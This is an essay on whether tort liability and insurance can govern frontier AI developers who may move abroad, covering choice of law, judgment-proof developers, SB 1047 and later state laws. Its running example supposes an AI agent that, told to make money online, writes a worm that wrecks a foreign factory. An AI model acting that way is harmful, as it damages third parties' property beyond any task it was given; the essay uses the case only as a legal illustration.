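# Liability and Insurance for Frontier AI When Developers Can Move Abroad

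## Liability, insurance and developers that can move

Liability law makes a person or company that harms someone else pay for the damage. Liability insurance covers that payment in return for a regular premium. Together they govern many dangerous activities, from driving to nuclear power. Lawyers, economists and legislators now debate how far liability and insurance can govern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as frontier developers.

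A country can enforce its rules on AI development only against developers within its reach, and a developer may leave or may never have been there. Liability may be harder to escape, because a claim can be brought where the harm occurred or where the developer has property or customers. Testing this idea on real cases requires some basic concepts from insurance and from tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation.

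### How a claim works

Suppose a developer in one country releases an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A customer tells it to make money online. In pursuit of that goal the agent writes a computer worm, which spreads to a factory in a second country and wrecks the machines there. Neither the customer nor the developer wanted or predicted this. (The example combines two scenarios from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.)

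To recover anything, the factory's owner must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. In the United States and other common-law countries this is usually easy, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, even without a contract. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. If the agent had only defrauded a consumer, the victim might have no negligence claim.

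The owner must then show breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by releasing the agent without checking whether it would write malware. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of breach, and a violation of a safety statute as even stronger evidence.

Causation is harder to prove. The owner must show that this agent's worm did the damage, and that the developer would have held the agent back or added a safeguard if it had tested properly. Nobody can yet reliably trace such a chain through the inside of a model. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be able to handle this, since judges have often relaxed the proof of causation for plaintiffs with strong evidence of carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out a more basic obstacle, which is that a victim may never learn that AI played any part.

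If the owner also proves the damage, the court gives judgment for a sum of money. If the developer was reckless, the court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter. The owner then has to collect the money from the developer's reachable assets, which are the property, income and insurance that lie at home or in a country whose courts will enforce the judgment. The parties settle most viable claims before judgment, for amounts based on what they expect the later steps to yield. Insurers usually pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites estimates that they make 90 per cent of all payments to tort victims.

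The claim described so far is for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan judges that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today.

Under strict liability, the factory's owner would not have to prove breach. The developer would have to pay for the machines even if it had tested the agent as carefully as possible. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and they hesitate to add others.

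Product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for defective products, focuses on the agent itself rather than the company's conduct. The owner would argue that a safer design was feasible, which is close to a negligence claim, or that the agent behaved less safely than a consumer could expect, which is a stricter standard. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Product liability also requires a sale or commercial distribution, so the owner would have to rely on negligence if thieves had stolen the agent or the developer had run it only for its own purposes.

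### What the prospect of paying does, and when it fails

A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of this incentive, and its main weakness, in a simple model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In the model, *x* is the cost of an injurer's care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimizes the total *x + p(x)L*. At that level, one more dollar of care reduces the expected loss by one dollar. An injurer who must pay *L* after every accident faces the same total, and so chooses the same level of care.

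This no longer holds when the injurer owns less than *L*. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof because it cannot pay a judgment in full, so the judgment does not fully deter it. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since either would take everything they have. An injurer who has assets of *y* and is indifferent to risk minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and takes less care. It may also take up an activity it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

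Ramakrishnan gives figures for an AI developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. Without precautions, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, and from the figures we can calculate what each would cost society and what it would cost the developer under strict liability.

| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus developer's own expected loss |
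|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Society does best by far with the comprehensive regime. The developer, with only $5 billion to lose, does best with the basic one.

Negligence can improve on this, because a developer that takes due care owes nothing. If courts demanded the advanced regime, the developer could avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million the basic regime really costs it. Shavell proved the general result, and it is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for opposing strict liability for catastrophic AI harm. But if courts demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would still do better to stay careless at $60 million than to comply at $200 million. Shavell's proof allows for this, since injurers with low enough assets act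 negligently whatever the rule.

Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay a claim of that size without insurance, but smaller developers might not be able to. The worst risks Ramakrishnan considers involve damage of a trillion dollars or more, which would bankrupt even the richest developers.

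A developer's total wealth is also the wrong measure of what a victim abroad can collect. A company can place a dangerous business in a subsidiary that owns very little, or keep its property in countries whose courts will not enforce a foreign judgment. If the factory's owner cannot reach any of its assets, even a rich developer is judgment-proof.

One remedy is to bar people from a risky activity unless they hold enough assets or enough insurance. Shavell (2005) analyses both rules, the second of which is compulsory insurance. Insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof party has little reason to buy full cover. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought cover for a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses they would never have had to pay.

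### What insurers do besides paying

When an insurer bears a loss, the policyholder has less reason to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter this by charging riskier customers more, leaving the first part of any loss with the policyholder, inspecting the business, making cover conditional on certain safety practices, and refusing to cover the worst risks. They can also refuse a claim if the policyholder breaks the terms.

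Some insurers also try to make the whole activity safer. American car insurers financed crash ratings and lobbied for airbag mandates (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, is hopeful that AI insurers will do the same. For example, they could have testers attack a model to find its weaknesses before agreeing to cover it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor.

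Whether all this outweighs moral hazard depends largely on how well insurers can observe the care policyholders take. In Shavell's model, if insurers can observe care and adjust the premium to it, policyholders buy full cover and take the efficient amount of care. If insurers cannot observe care, policyholders buy partial cover and tend to take too little care. An insurer can easily check whether a plant has a safety device, but it is much harder to check how well the plant trains its operators. Much of the care in developing an AI model is probably also hard to observe, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will manage to assess it.

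None of this works without liability. A liability policy covers what the policyholder owes to others. If the developer owes the factory nothing, its insurer owes nothing either, and the premium can stay low however dangerous the agent is. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, raise this objection to a group of experts who had recommended insurance as an incentive for AI companies while giving little space to liability. They add that legally requiring developers to buy insurance would not solve the problem, because the premium would still not track the risk.

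Third parties like the factory's owner lose the most from such a gap. A developer's customers can bargain over terms or go elsewhere, and Trout finds that this kind of market pressure often partly substitutes for liability. The factory's owner never dealt with the developer and so can't apply that pressure. Without liability, neither the developer nor the insurer bears the owner's loss.

### Three ways out of a rule

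Jurisdictional defection means escape from a rule in one of three ways. A developer can move its headquarters, staff or training runs to another country. A foreign developer can stay outside the rule's reach and serve users over the internet. Or a government can decline to adopt or enforce the rule, or withdraw it, so that developers escape it without moving.

How much each form matters depends on where the developers are, and at present the United States and China dominate. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI survey. California received $218 billion of the $285.9 billion in private AI investment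 that went to the United States that year. The two countries also account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data up to August 2026.

A rule made in Washington or Sacramento would therefore cover most frontier developers today, and the main worry there is that they might leave or that Chinese rivals would gain. Nearly every other government already faces the second form of defection, because the developers are abroad.

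A licensing regime requires a company to get permission before it develops or deploys certain systems. A developer can avoid a training licence by training abroad, and a foreign developer never has to apply for one. A licence to sell is harder to avoid because a government can block unlicensed services from its market, though it will struggle to stop people from downloading a model published abroad. Development rules, such as a duty to test a model during training or to guard it against theft, apply where the work happens, so a company that moves the work abroad is no longer subject to those rules or to inspection.

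A treaty can close some of these routes by getting many governments to adopt the same rule. But it binds only the states that join, so developers can still move to any capable country that stays out. Members can also leave the treaty or quietly fail to enforce it.

The third form threatens every kind of rule, and there are already examples in the United States. Federal policy shifted towards deregulation even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have assigned liability to developers, and a year later signed SB 53, which focuses on transparency. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million even for an incident that causes over 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. That maximum is 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion loss.

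Governments can also withdraw liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, supervised by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. If the customer in the example had deliberately asked for the worm, the factory's owner might have no claim against a certified developer. National legislators could achieve a similar result through pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Weil and Arnold oppose both routes where the only condition is a light one, such as disclosure or outside verification, because a protected developer would have much less reason to take precautions that the rules did not expressly require.

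## Why liability can reach a developer outside the country

Suppose the factory in the earlier example is in Germany. The developer may have trained its agent in California, or moved to Abu Dhabi and trained it there. According to the argument for liability, the move should make little difference to the factory's owner. A German court would apply German law either way. If the developer sells to German customers, it probably has income or property within the court's reach. The owner can also sue without waiting for the American or Emirati government to agree to anything.

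### The law follows the harm

When a dispute involves several countries, a court has to decide which country's law to apply, which lawyers call choice of law. Under a place-of-harm rule, the court applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted. Courts in every EU country except Denmark follow this rule under *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II. Only direct damage counts, so if the German factory has a French parent company that loses profits, German law still applies because the machines were in Germany. The applicable law determines whether the developer is liable without fault, what defences it has and how much it owes.

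This rule has exceptions. If the developer and the victim are based in the same country, the court applies that country's law. It can also apply another country's law if the case is much more closely connected with that country, for instance through a contract between the two sides. A customer who accepted the developer's terms may therefore be subject to a different law from the factory's owner, who never dealt with the developer. Businesses can agree in advance which law will govern claims between them, but their agreement cannot take away the rights of third parties.

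Rome II has a separate rule for product liability, which depends on where the product is sold. The court applies the law of the victim's home country if the product was on the market there. If it was not, the court tries the country where the buyer acquired the product, and then the country where the damage occurred, under the same condition. If the developer could not reasonably foresee such sales, the law of its own country applies instead. A company that sells worldwide over the internet could hardly use this defence, but one that blocked German users, and whose agent reached Germany only through the worm, might have a chance.

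The rules in the country where a model was trained also have some influence. When European judges assess a developer's conduct, they must take account, as far as is appropriate, of the safety rules in force where it acted. A developer from a country without testing rules could cite their absence in its defence against a negligence claim, but this would help it much less under strict liability.

Each US state has its own approach to choice of law, but many follow the Second Restatement, a summary of the law for judges that the American Law Institute published in 1971. Under *Excerpts from the 2nd Restatement*, a court looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the event and the parties. It considers where the injury happened, where the defendant acted, where the parties are based and where any relationship between them is centred. For personal injuries it applies the law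 of the place of injury unless another state has a closer relationship. That law usually sets the standard of care too. American courts will therefore often reach the same result as European ones, but a developer has more room in American courts to argue for the law of the place where it trained the model.

A place-of-harm rule also treats competitors alike. If an American developer's AI agent and a Chinese developer's AI agent each wreck a factory in Ohio, the same law applies to both developers, so a strict American law gives the Chinese developer no advantage in America. American developers could fairly complain only if American courts also applied that law to harm in China, where their Chinese rivals would face a more lenient one.

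### What a market gives a claimant to collect

A favourable law does little for a victim who cannot collect damages. But a developer that sells in a rich country tends to build up assets there, such as subscription income, unpaid invoices, offices, servers and trademarks. If it refuses to pay a judgment, it risks losing those assets and its future sales in that country. MLex, a regulatory news service, describes the European market as so large and profitable that companies can hardly do without it.

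Doing business in a country also helps its courts claim jurisdiction over a foreign company. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese developer MiniMax in California over Hailuo AI, which generates images and videos, including some of the studios' characters. MiniMax's Shanghai and Singapore companies argued that American courts had no jurisdiction over them. In 2026 the court disagreed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). It held that the defendants' application to register the name MiniMax as an American trademark was enough to establish jurisdiction at this early stage of the case.

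The case was slow to get this far. Specialists told the studios that serving the legal papers in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. After 90 days, the judge threatened to dismiss the case. The 2026 ruling only allowed the suit to continue, and if the studios win, they will still have to find assets to collect from.

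The studios could still bring their case without the Chinese government adopting any rule on AI or an American regulator acting. Private claims also offer some protection when a government does not enforce its rules, because victims have their own reasons to sue. That protection disappears if a legislature abolishes the claim.

### Regulators can use the market too

Other kinds of rules, like liability, can apply to a product wherever it is sold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act sometimes applies to companies outside the EU, and that providers from other countries must appoint a representative in the EU. A company that moved its training abroad but kept selling in the EU would still be subject to the Act.

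Legislators can also combine the two approaches. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (September 2025) announced the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products so that people could sue over the harm they cause. The bill would require a foreign developer to name an agent to receive legal papers before offering a system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop any developer that failed to do so. Such a rule would have spared the film studios much of their delay.

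Liability therefore has an advantage over rules that depend on where a developer is located or does its work. An American order from June 2026 shows how such a rule can fall short. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that any business could download and run. The order did not bind Z.ai, which was free to supply the users Anthropic had lost. Under a place-of-harm rule, both companies would be subject to the same law for damage in the same country, though a developer that gives its model away may have few assets there for a victim to collect.

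The case for liability is weaker than the case for market-access regulation, because a claim for damages usually has to wait until someone is hurt, and a regulator can act earlier. Both lose force when a company has no assets or sales in the country. But liability adds many possible enforcers who do not depend on an agency's budget or the politicians who oversee it.

### What a developer would save by leaving

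Whether a developer would leave to avoid liability depends partly on how much it expects to pay. Let *p* be the chance that its model causes a certain harm, *q* the chance that a court then holds it liable, *D* the damages and *W* its reachable assets. Its expected payment is

*p × q × min(D, W)*

where min(*D*, *W*) is the smaller of the two amounts, since a victim cannot collect more than the court can reach.

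The following illustrative figures are based on a 1% chance of harm, a 50% chance of liability, and a developer with $50 billion in reachable assets if it stays and $0.2 billion if it leaves.

| Damages | Developer's choice | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment | What the developer gains by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Stay | $20m | $10m | $5m |
| $2 billion | Leave | $20m | $1m | $0.5m |
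| $500 billion | Stay | $5,000m | $250m | $125m |
| $500 billion | Leave | $5,000m | $1m | $0.5m |

With damages of $2 billion, leaving saves the developer $9 million. If leaving means giving up a rich market, a company of this size would probably lose far more than that in profits, so the move makes no sense. Liability for ordinary harm should therefore drive few large developers away. It should also make them more careful, but not careful enough, because they expect to pay for only half of the harm they cause.

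If damages are $500 billion, leaving saves the developer $249 million. That is a much stronger incentive to leave, but the market may still be worth more. The larger problem is that a developer facing such damages is judgment-proof even if it stays. Halving the risk would be worth $2.5 billion to society, but the developer would spend at most $125 million to do it.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, one of the main advocates of AI liability, accepts this limit. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, but concedes that this fails for a risk that causes no smaller accidents before a catastrophe.

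The calculation also assumes that leaving means giving up the market. Moving the headquarters or the training runs does not change *W* if the property and income stay behind. The risk is that a developer keeps its customers but holds its assets elsewhere, which saves it the $9 million at little cost. A move can also lower *q*, because evidence and witnesses are harder to obtain abroad. If *q* fell from 50% to 25%, the $10 million payment would drop to $5 million even if every asset stayed within reach.

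In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expects AI companies to separate their assets from their customers, much as the finance industry has done. In one example, a holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from an Irish firm, runs it in a rented Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Shipowners already register vessels in Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, even though ships are much easier to track than software.

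This objection is serious for small companies that sell dubious services. It is less convincing for today's frontier developers, which need enormous data centres and well-known brands, and whose corporate customers want someone to hold responsible. Nussbaum agrees that large firms with a lot to lose own the most effective systems, but expects models to become smaller and cheaper and to spread to less constrained organisations.

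Insurance can restore some of the compensation that victims lose when a developer leaves. Under Rome II, a victim may claim directly from the liable party's insurer if either the law governing the harm or the law governing the policy allows it. Suppose the developer that left had $1 billion of cover from an insurer in Germany. The victims could then collect up to $1.2 billion, and the expected payment for the $2 billion harm would rise from $1 million to $6 million. The insurer would bear most of this and would have reason to charge for it. But a judgment-proof developer would be unlikely to buy such a policy unless it had to.

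### Whether the fear of losing developers matters anyway

Governments may weaken liability law because they fear that developers will leave, even if few would. Abungu makes this argument against strict liability in *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Countries want the economic and military benefits of AI, and the British government had said that putting too much responsibility on developers might discourage them from building it. Abungu gives strict liability less than a 15% chance of adoption, partly for this reason and partly because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

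A commenter replied that liability would depend on where the harm occurred. A Chinese company that wanted to make a lot of money would have to sell in America and Europe, and would therefore face their law wherever it had its offices. Abungu agreed about compliance but said that countries still want the offices and worry about scaring companies away. The commenter said this worry made sense only if having an office in a country increased a company's liability, which a place-of-harm rule would prevent. Leaving the American or European market, however, would be enormously expensive.

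The commenter has the better argument about developers' incentives, although a company with few other assets in the country does take on some extra exposure by opening an office there, since the office is itself a reachable asset. Abungu is more persuasive about governments. A minister may block liability out of a belief, correct or not, that it will drive the country's AI industry abroad, and developers have a strong incentive to encourage that belief.

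In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe this competition between governments as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies can withdraw from the market. Countries also compete for investment, and companies play them off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues think the Trump administration's withdrawal of federal AI safety measures in January 2025 may encourage companies to move to the United States. They expect countries to keep separate rules where their national interests are strongest, and think European standards are unlikely to spread to the rest of the world soon.

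Under private liability, victims can sue even if the government decides to tolerate a company's evasion. Companies can still lobby for immunity or withdraw from the market. Lancieri and colleagues point out that Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. But Meta and Apple kept selling their other products in Europe, so they gave up only part of their income there and left most of their assets within reach of European courts.

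Weil also concedes that if one country adopts strict liability alone, developers may shift their work to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for harm in the strict country, but victims might struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer without substantial assets there. Weil suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's liability judgments.

Such treaties would require less of governments than a common set of AI rules, because each country could keep its own liability law. But they would bring back the need for the home government's consent, and a country that attracts developers by sheltering them has little reason to sign. Treaties would therefore help most between countries that already trade heavily and trust each other's courts.

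### Harm that is hard to place

The place of harm is clear in the factory example, but in many other cases it is not. The Second Restatement notes that fraud, defamation and invasion of privacy often have no single place of injury, or injure someone in several states at once. Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy claims, so each European country applies its own rules to them. Both are among the more familiar harms from chatbots. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised difficult questions about which court should hear it and under which law.

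Tran argues that national liability law is inadequate for AI harm that crosses borders. One reason is that several companies may be involved. A firm in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. Countries also differ in how much compensation they award, how well their courts work and how mature their insurance markets are. A catastrophe could overwhelm the courts and finances of any single country.

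Tran considers international compensation schemes as possible models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up funds that paid people injured by vaccines, including those in countries with weak courts, without requiring proof of fault. Nuclear liability schemes add layers of public money above private insurance. But AI companies develop their products mainly for profit, so public money could create moral hazard and leave taxpayers with the losses while the companies keep the gains. Tran does not propose a specific scheme, and doubts that rival powers would easily agree on one.

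These objections affect some countries more than others. Germany has a valuable market and capable courts, so it can do a good deal on its own to help the factory's owner. A small or poor country may have neither. If it adopts strict liability, a developer can withdraw and lose little revenue, and a claimant who wins a judgment there may find no assets to collect. The patients in Tran's example may do best to sue the local firm. That firm could demand protection from its supplier by contract, but it would have little bargaining power if it had downloaded the model for free.

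Some harms fall outside liability almost everywhere. Weil doubts that anyone could claim damages for AI misinformation in an election, or for the harm that results when a developer publishes details of its methods. Publishing them helps competitors catch up, which could push the leading companies to take less care. That harm might be large, but the chain of causes would be too long for a court to trace back to the developer.

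### When the developer is a government

Liability also works poorly against governments. Many are immune from claims for damages, and Weil expects many future laws on AI liability to exempt them. Waiving the immunity might not achieve much, because officials, unlike companies, pay damages with public money and respond more to political pressure than to costs. If governments nationalised the leading AI laboratories as the technology became more powerful, liability would have much less influence over the laboratories. The same problem arises when laboratories stay private but officials use their models.

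Whether Rome II applies to a state-owned developer depends on the activity that caused the harm, not on who owns the developer. The regulation covers civil and commercial matters but excludes a state's liability for acts in the exercise of state authority, including claims against officials who act on its behalf. If a state-owned laboratory sold subscriptions to German businesses and its system wrecked a German factory, the normal place-of-harm rule would probably apply, and German law would govern the claim. The rule probably would not apply if a military laboratory's cyberweapon escaped and wrecked the factory. Even in the commercial case, applying German law would not determine whether the foreign state could claim immunity in a German court or whether its property in Germany could be seized.

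## California's SB 1047 and the warning that developers would leave

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made frontier developers answerable to the state for failing to guard against catastrophes. OpenAI warned that it would drive talent out of California, and some members of Congress warned that companies would leave too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so the warnings were never tested. But we can still work out from its final text what a developer could have gained by leaving.

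### Whom the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a developer as anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million. The definition also included companies that adapted such a model with extra training that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. On paper, the bill applied wherever a company had its headquarters or did the training, even abroad, and whether or not it had customers in California. It covered only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, so government laboratories fell outside it.

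One of the "critical harms" that the bill aimed to prevent did depend on geography. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, but only if the loss of that infrastructure would badly affect California. The bill set no such limit for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or for equally severe damage by a model that acted with little human oversight and in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

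Even if a developer fit the bill's broad definition, California's courts would still have needed jurisdiction over it, and the federal Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business done entirely elsewhere. In practice, the bill would have reached developers outside California mainly through the business they did or the harm they caused in the state.

### What a developer would have owed

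Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test it for critical harms and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

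Most of these duties required reasonable care, so the bill was closer to negligence than to strict liability. When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's safety protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models.

Only the state's Attorney General could sue for fines or damages under the bill, although employees could ask a court for an order enforcing its whistleblower protections. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, the developer faced a fine of up to 10 per cent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine would be $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for each later one. The court could add damages and punitive damages. The Attorney General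 could also act over an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone was hurt.

SB 1047 would have preserved victims' existing legal claims without adding new ones. The owner of the wrecked factory could still have sued the developer for negligence, and would probably have had a stronger case if the developer had violated the bill's requirements.

Two further provisions dealt with attempts to avoid liability. A developer could not use its contracts to waive liability under the bill or shift it to customers. If related companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, in a way that would frustrate recovery, the court had to hold them all liable as far as the law allowed. The second provision only partly addresses the shell companies Nussbaum describes, because a California court could have ignored the corporate structure but would still have needed a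 foreign court's help to seize money held abroad.

SB 1047 did not require developers to carry insurance, so a developer that could not pay damages for a catastrophe would have remained judgment-proof.

### What leaving would have achieved

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and state laws would form a patchwork. It also predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere", and endorsed a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

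Wiener called this warning a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any business that offered services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered (Fortune, 2024).

Wiener was clearly right about incorporation. A developer that reincorporated in Delaware or Texas would have owed the same duties. Moving the training runs would have helped a little more. The developer could have argued that California had no authority to regulate how it trained a model in Nevada, and the Attorney General would have found it harder to check compliance. But if the developer then sold the model in California, it would still have owed the duties that applied before release and been liable for harm there.

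Lofgren's other possibility, withholding models from California, was more realistic but would have been expensive, because the developer would have lost its Californian customers. California's courts would still have had jurisdiction over a company with offices and staff in San Francisco. To escape the bill, a developer would have had to move its operations out of the state as well as stop selling there, and even then the bill could still have applied if its model did damage in California.

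OpenAI itself predicted that people would leave, which is harder to test against the bill's text. The bill would have required little or nothing of an entrepreneur who did not train or adapt models at the scale it set, or run a large computing cluster. But it could have affected start-ups indirectly. A developer's duties extended to modified copies of its model, so some developers might have stopped publishing models for anyone to download, which would have hurt start-ups that build on them. Those start-ups would have been hurt in Texas too, so they had a reason to oppose the bill but little reason to move.

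### The veto and the laws that followed

The legislature passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, he objected mainly to how the bill selected models, rather than to the risk that companies would leave. It selected them by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the public would have a false sense of security.

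Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Wiener's office says SB 53 turns safety commitments that developers had already made voluntarily into law. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that all three laws use the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. They therefore did little to address Newsom's objection to selecting models by size, but they did change the consequence of breaking the rules.

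| Measure | Status | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed 2024 | 72 hours | Yearly | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1m, then $3m |
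| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $3m for repeat violations |

The New York dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois audit dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. The state might be able to fine a developer for several violations at once, but it would take a hundred maximum fines to reach $100 million.

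State authorities collect the fines under all three laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give injured people no new right to sue the developer, and they leave existing tort claims unchanged. SB 315 appears to do the same. The laws may still help plaintiffs indirectly. Developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a lawyer can later compare the plan with what the company did. Victims could also learn from incident reports that AI contributed to their loss, but only if the reports become public.

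### Losing the claim while every company stays

A legislature can help a developer more by granting it full immunity than any move abroad could. In the earlier example with damages of $2 billion, leaving saved the developer $9 million of an expected $10 million payment, but it lost access to a rich market. Full immunity reduces the chance of liability to zero, so the developer saves the whole $10 million and keeps its customers. It also removes the developer's financial reason to halve the risk, which without immunity would save it $5 million in expected payments.

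None of the measures discussed here would give frontier developers immunity quite that broad. The usual protection is a safe harbour, which shields a company from certain claims if it meets certain conditions. Ball's proposal would protect developers certified by private bodies, but only from tort claims over their customers' misuse. If misuse accounted for half of the expected claims in the example, the developer's expected payment would fall to $5 million.

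State senator Jerry McNerney put a similar idea into a Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. As introduced, the bill would have let a developer use certification by a state-approved private body as a defence when sued over an injury or property damage. It did not become law that year. Virginia's legislators considered licensing private verifiers in 2026 but enacted only a study of the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

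The argument for a safe harbour is that liability gives developers only a weak incentive to be careful. The developer in the example bears only half of the harm it causes, and a court may take years to decide what reasonable care required. A demanding certifier could tell the developer what to do now, and might reduce the risk more than liability does. But developers would choose among certifiers and presumably pay them, so the certifiers would have a reason to be lenient. If they were, the public would have neither good standards nor the threat of a lawsuit. A safe harbour would be less risky if it let victims sue even certified developers over serious carelessness.

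### Federal pre-emption

Congress could eliminate AI developers' liability under state law nationwide. It came close to broadly pre-empting state AI law in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The next serious attempt was much narrower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before formally introducing it (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and would impose similar federal duties in their place, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

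According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft preserves common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and state laws on the deployment and use of AI. The factory's owner could therefore still bring an ordinary tort claim.

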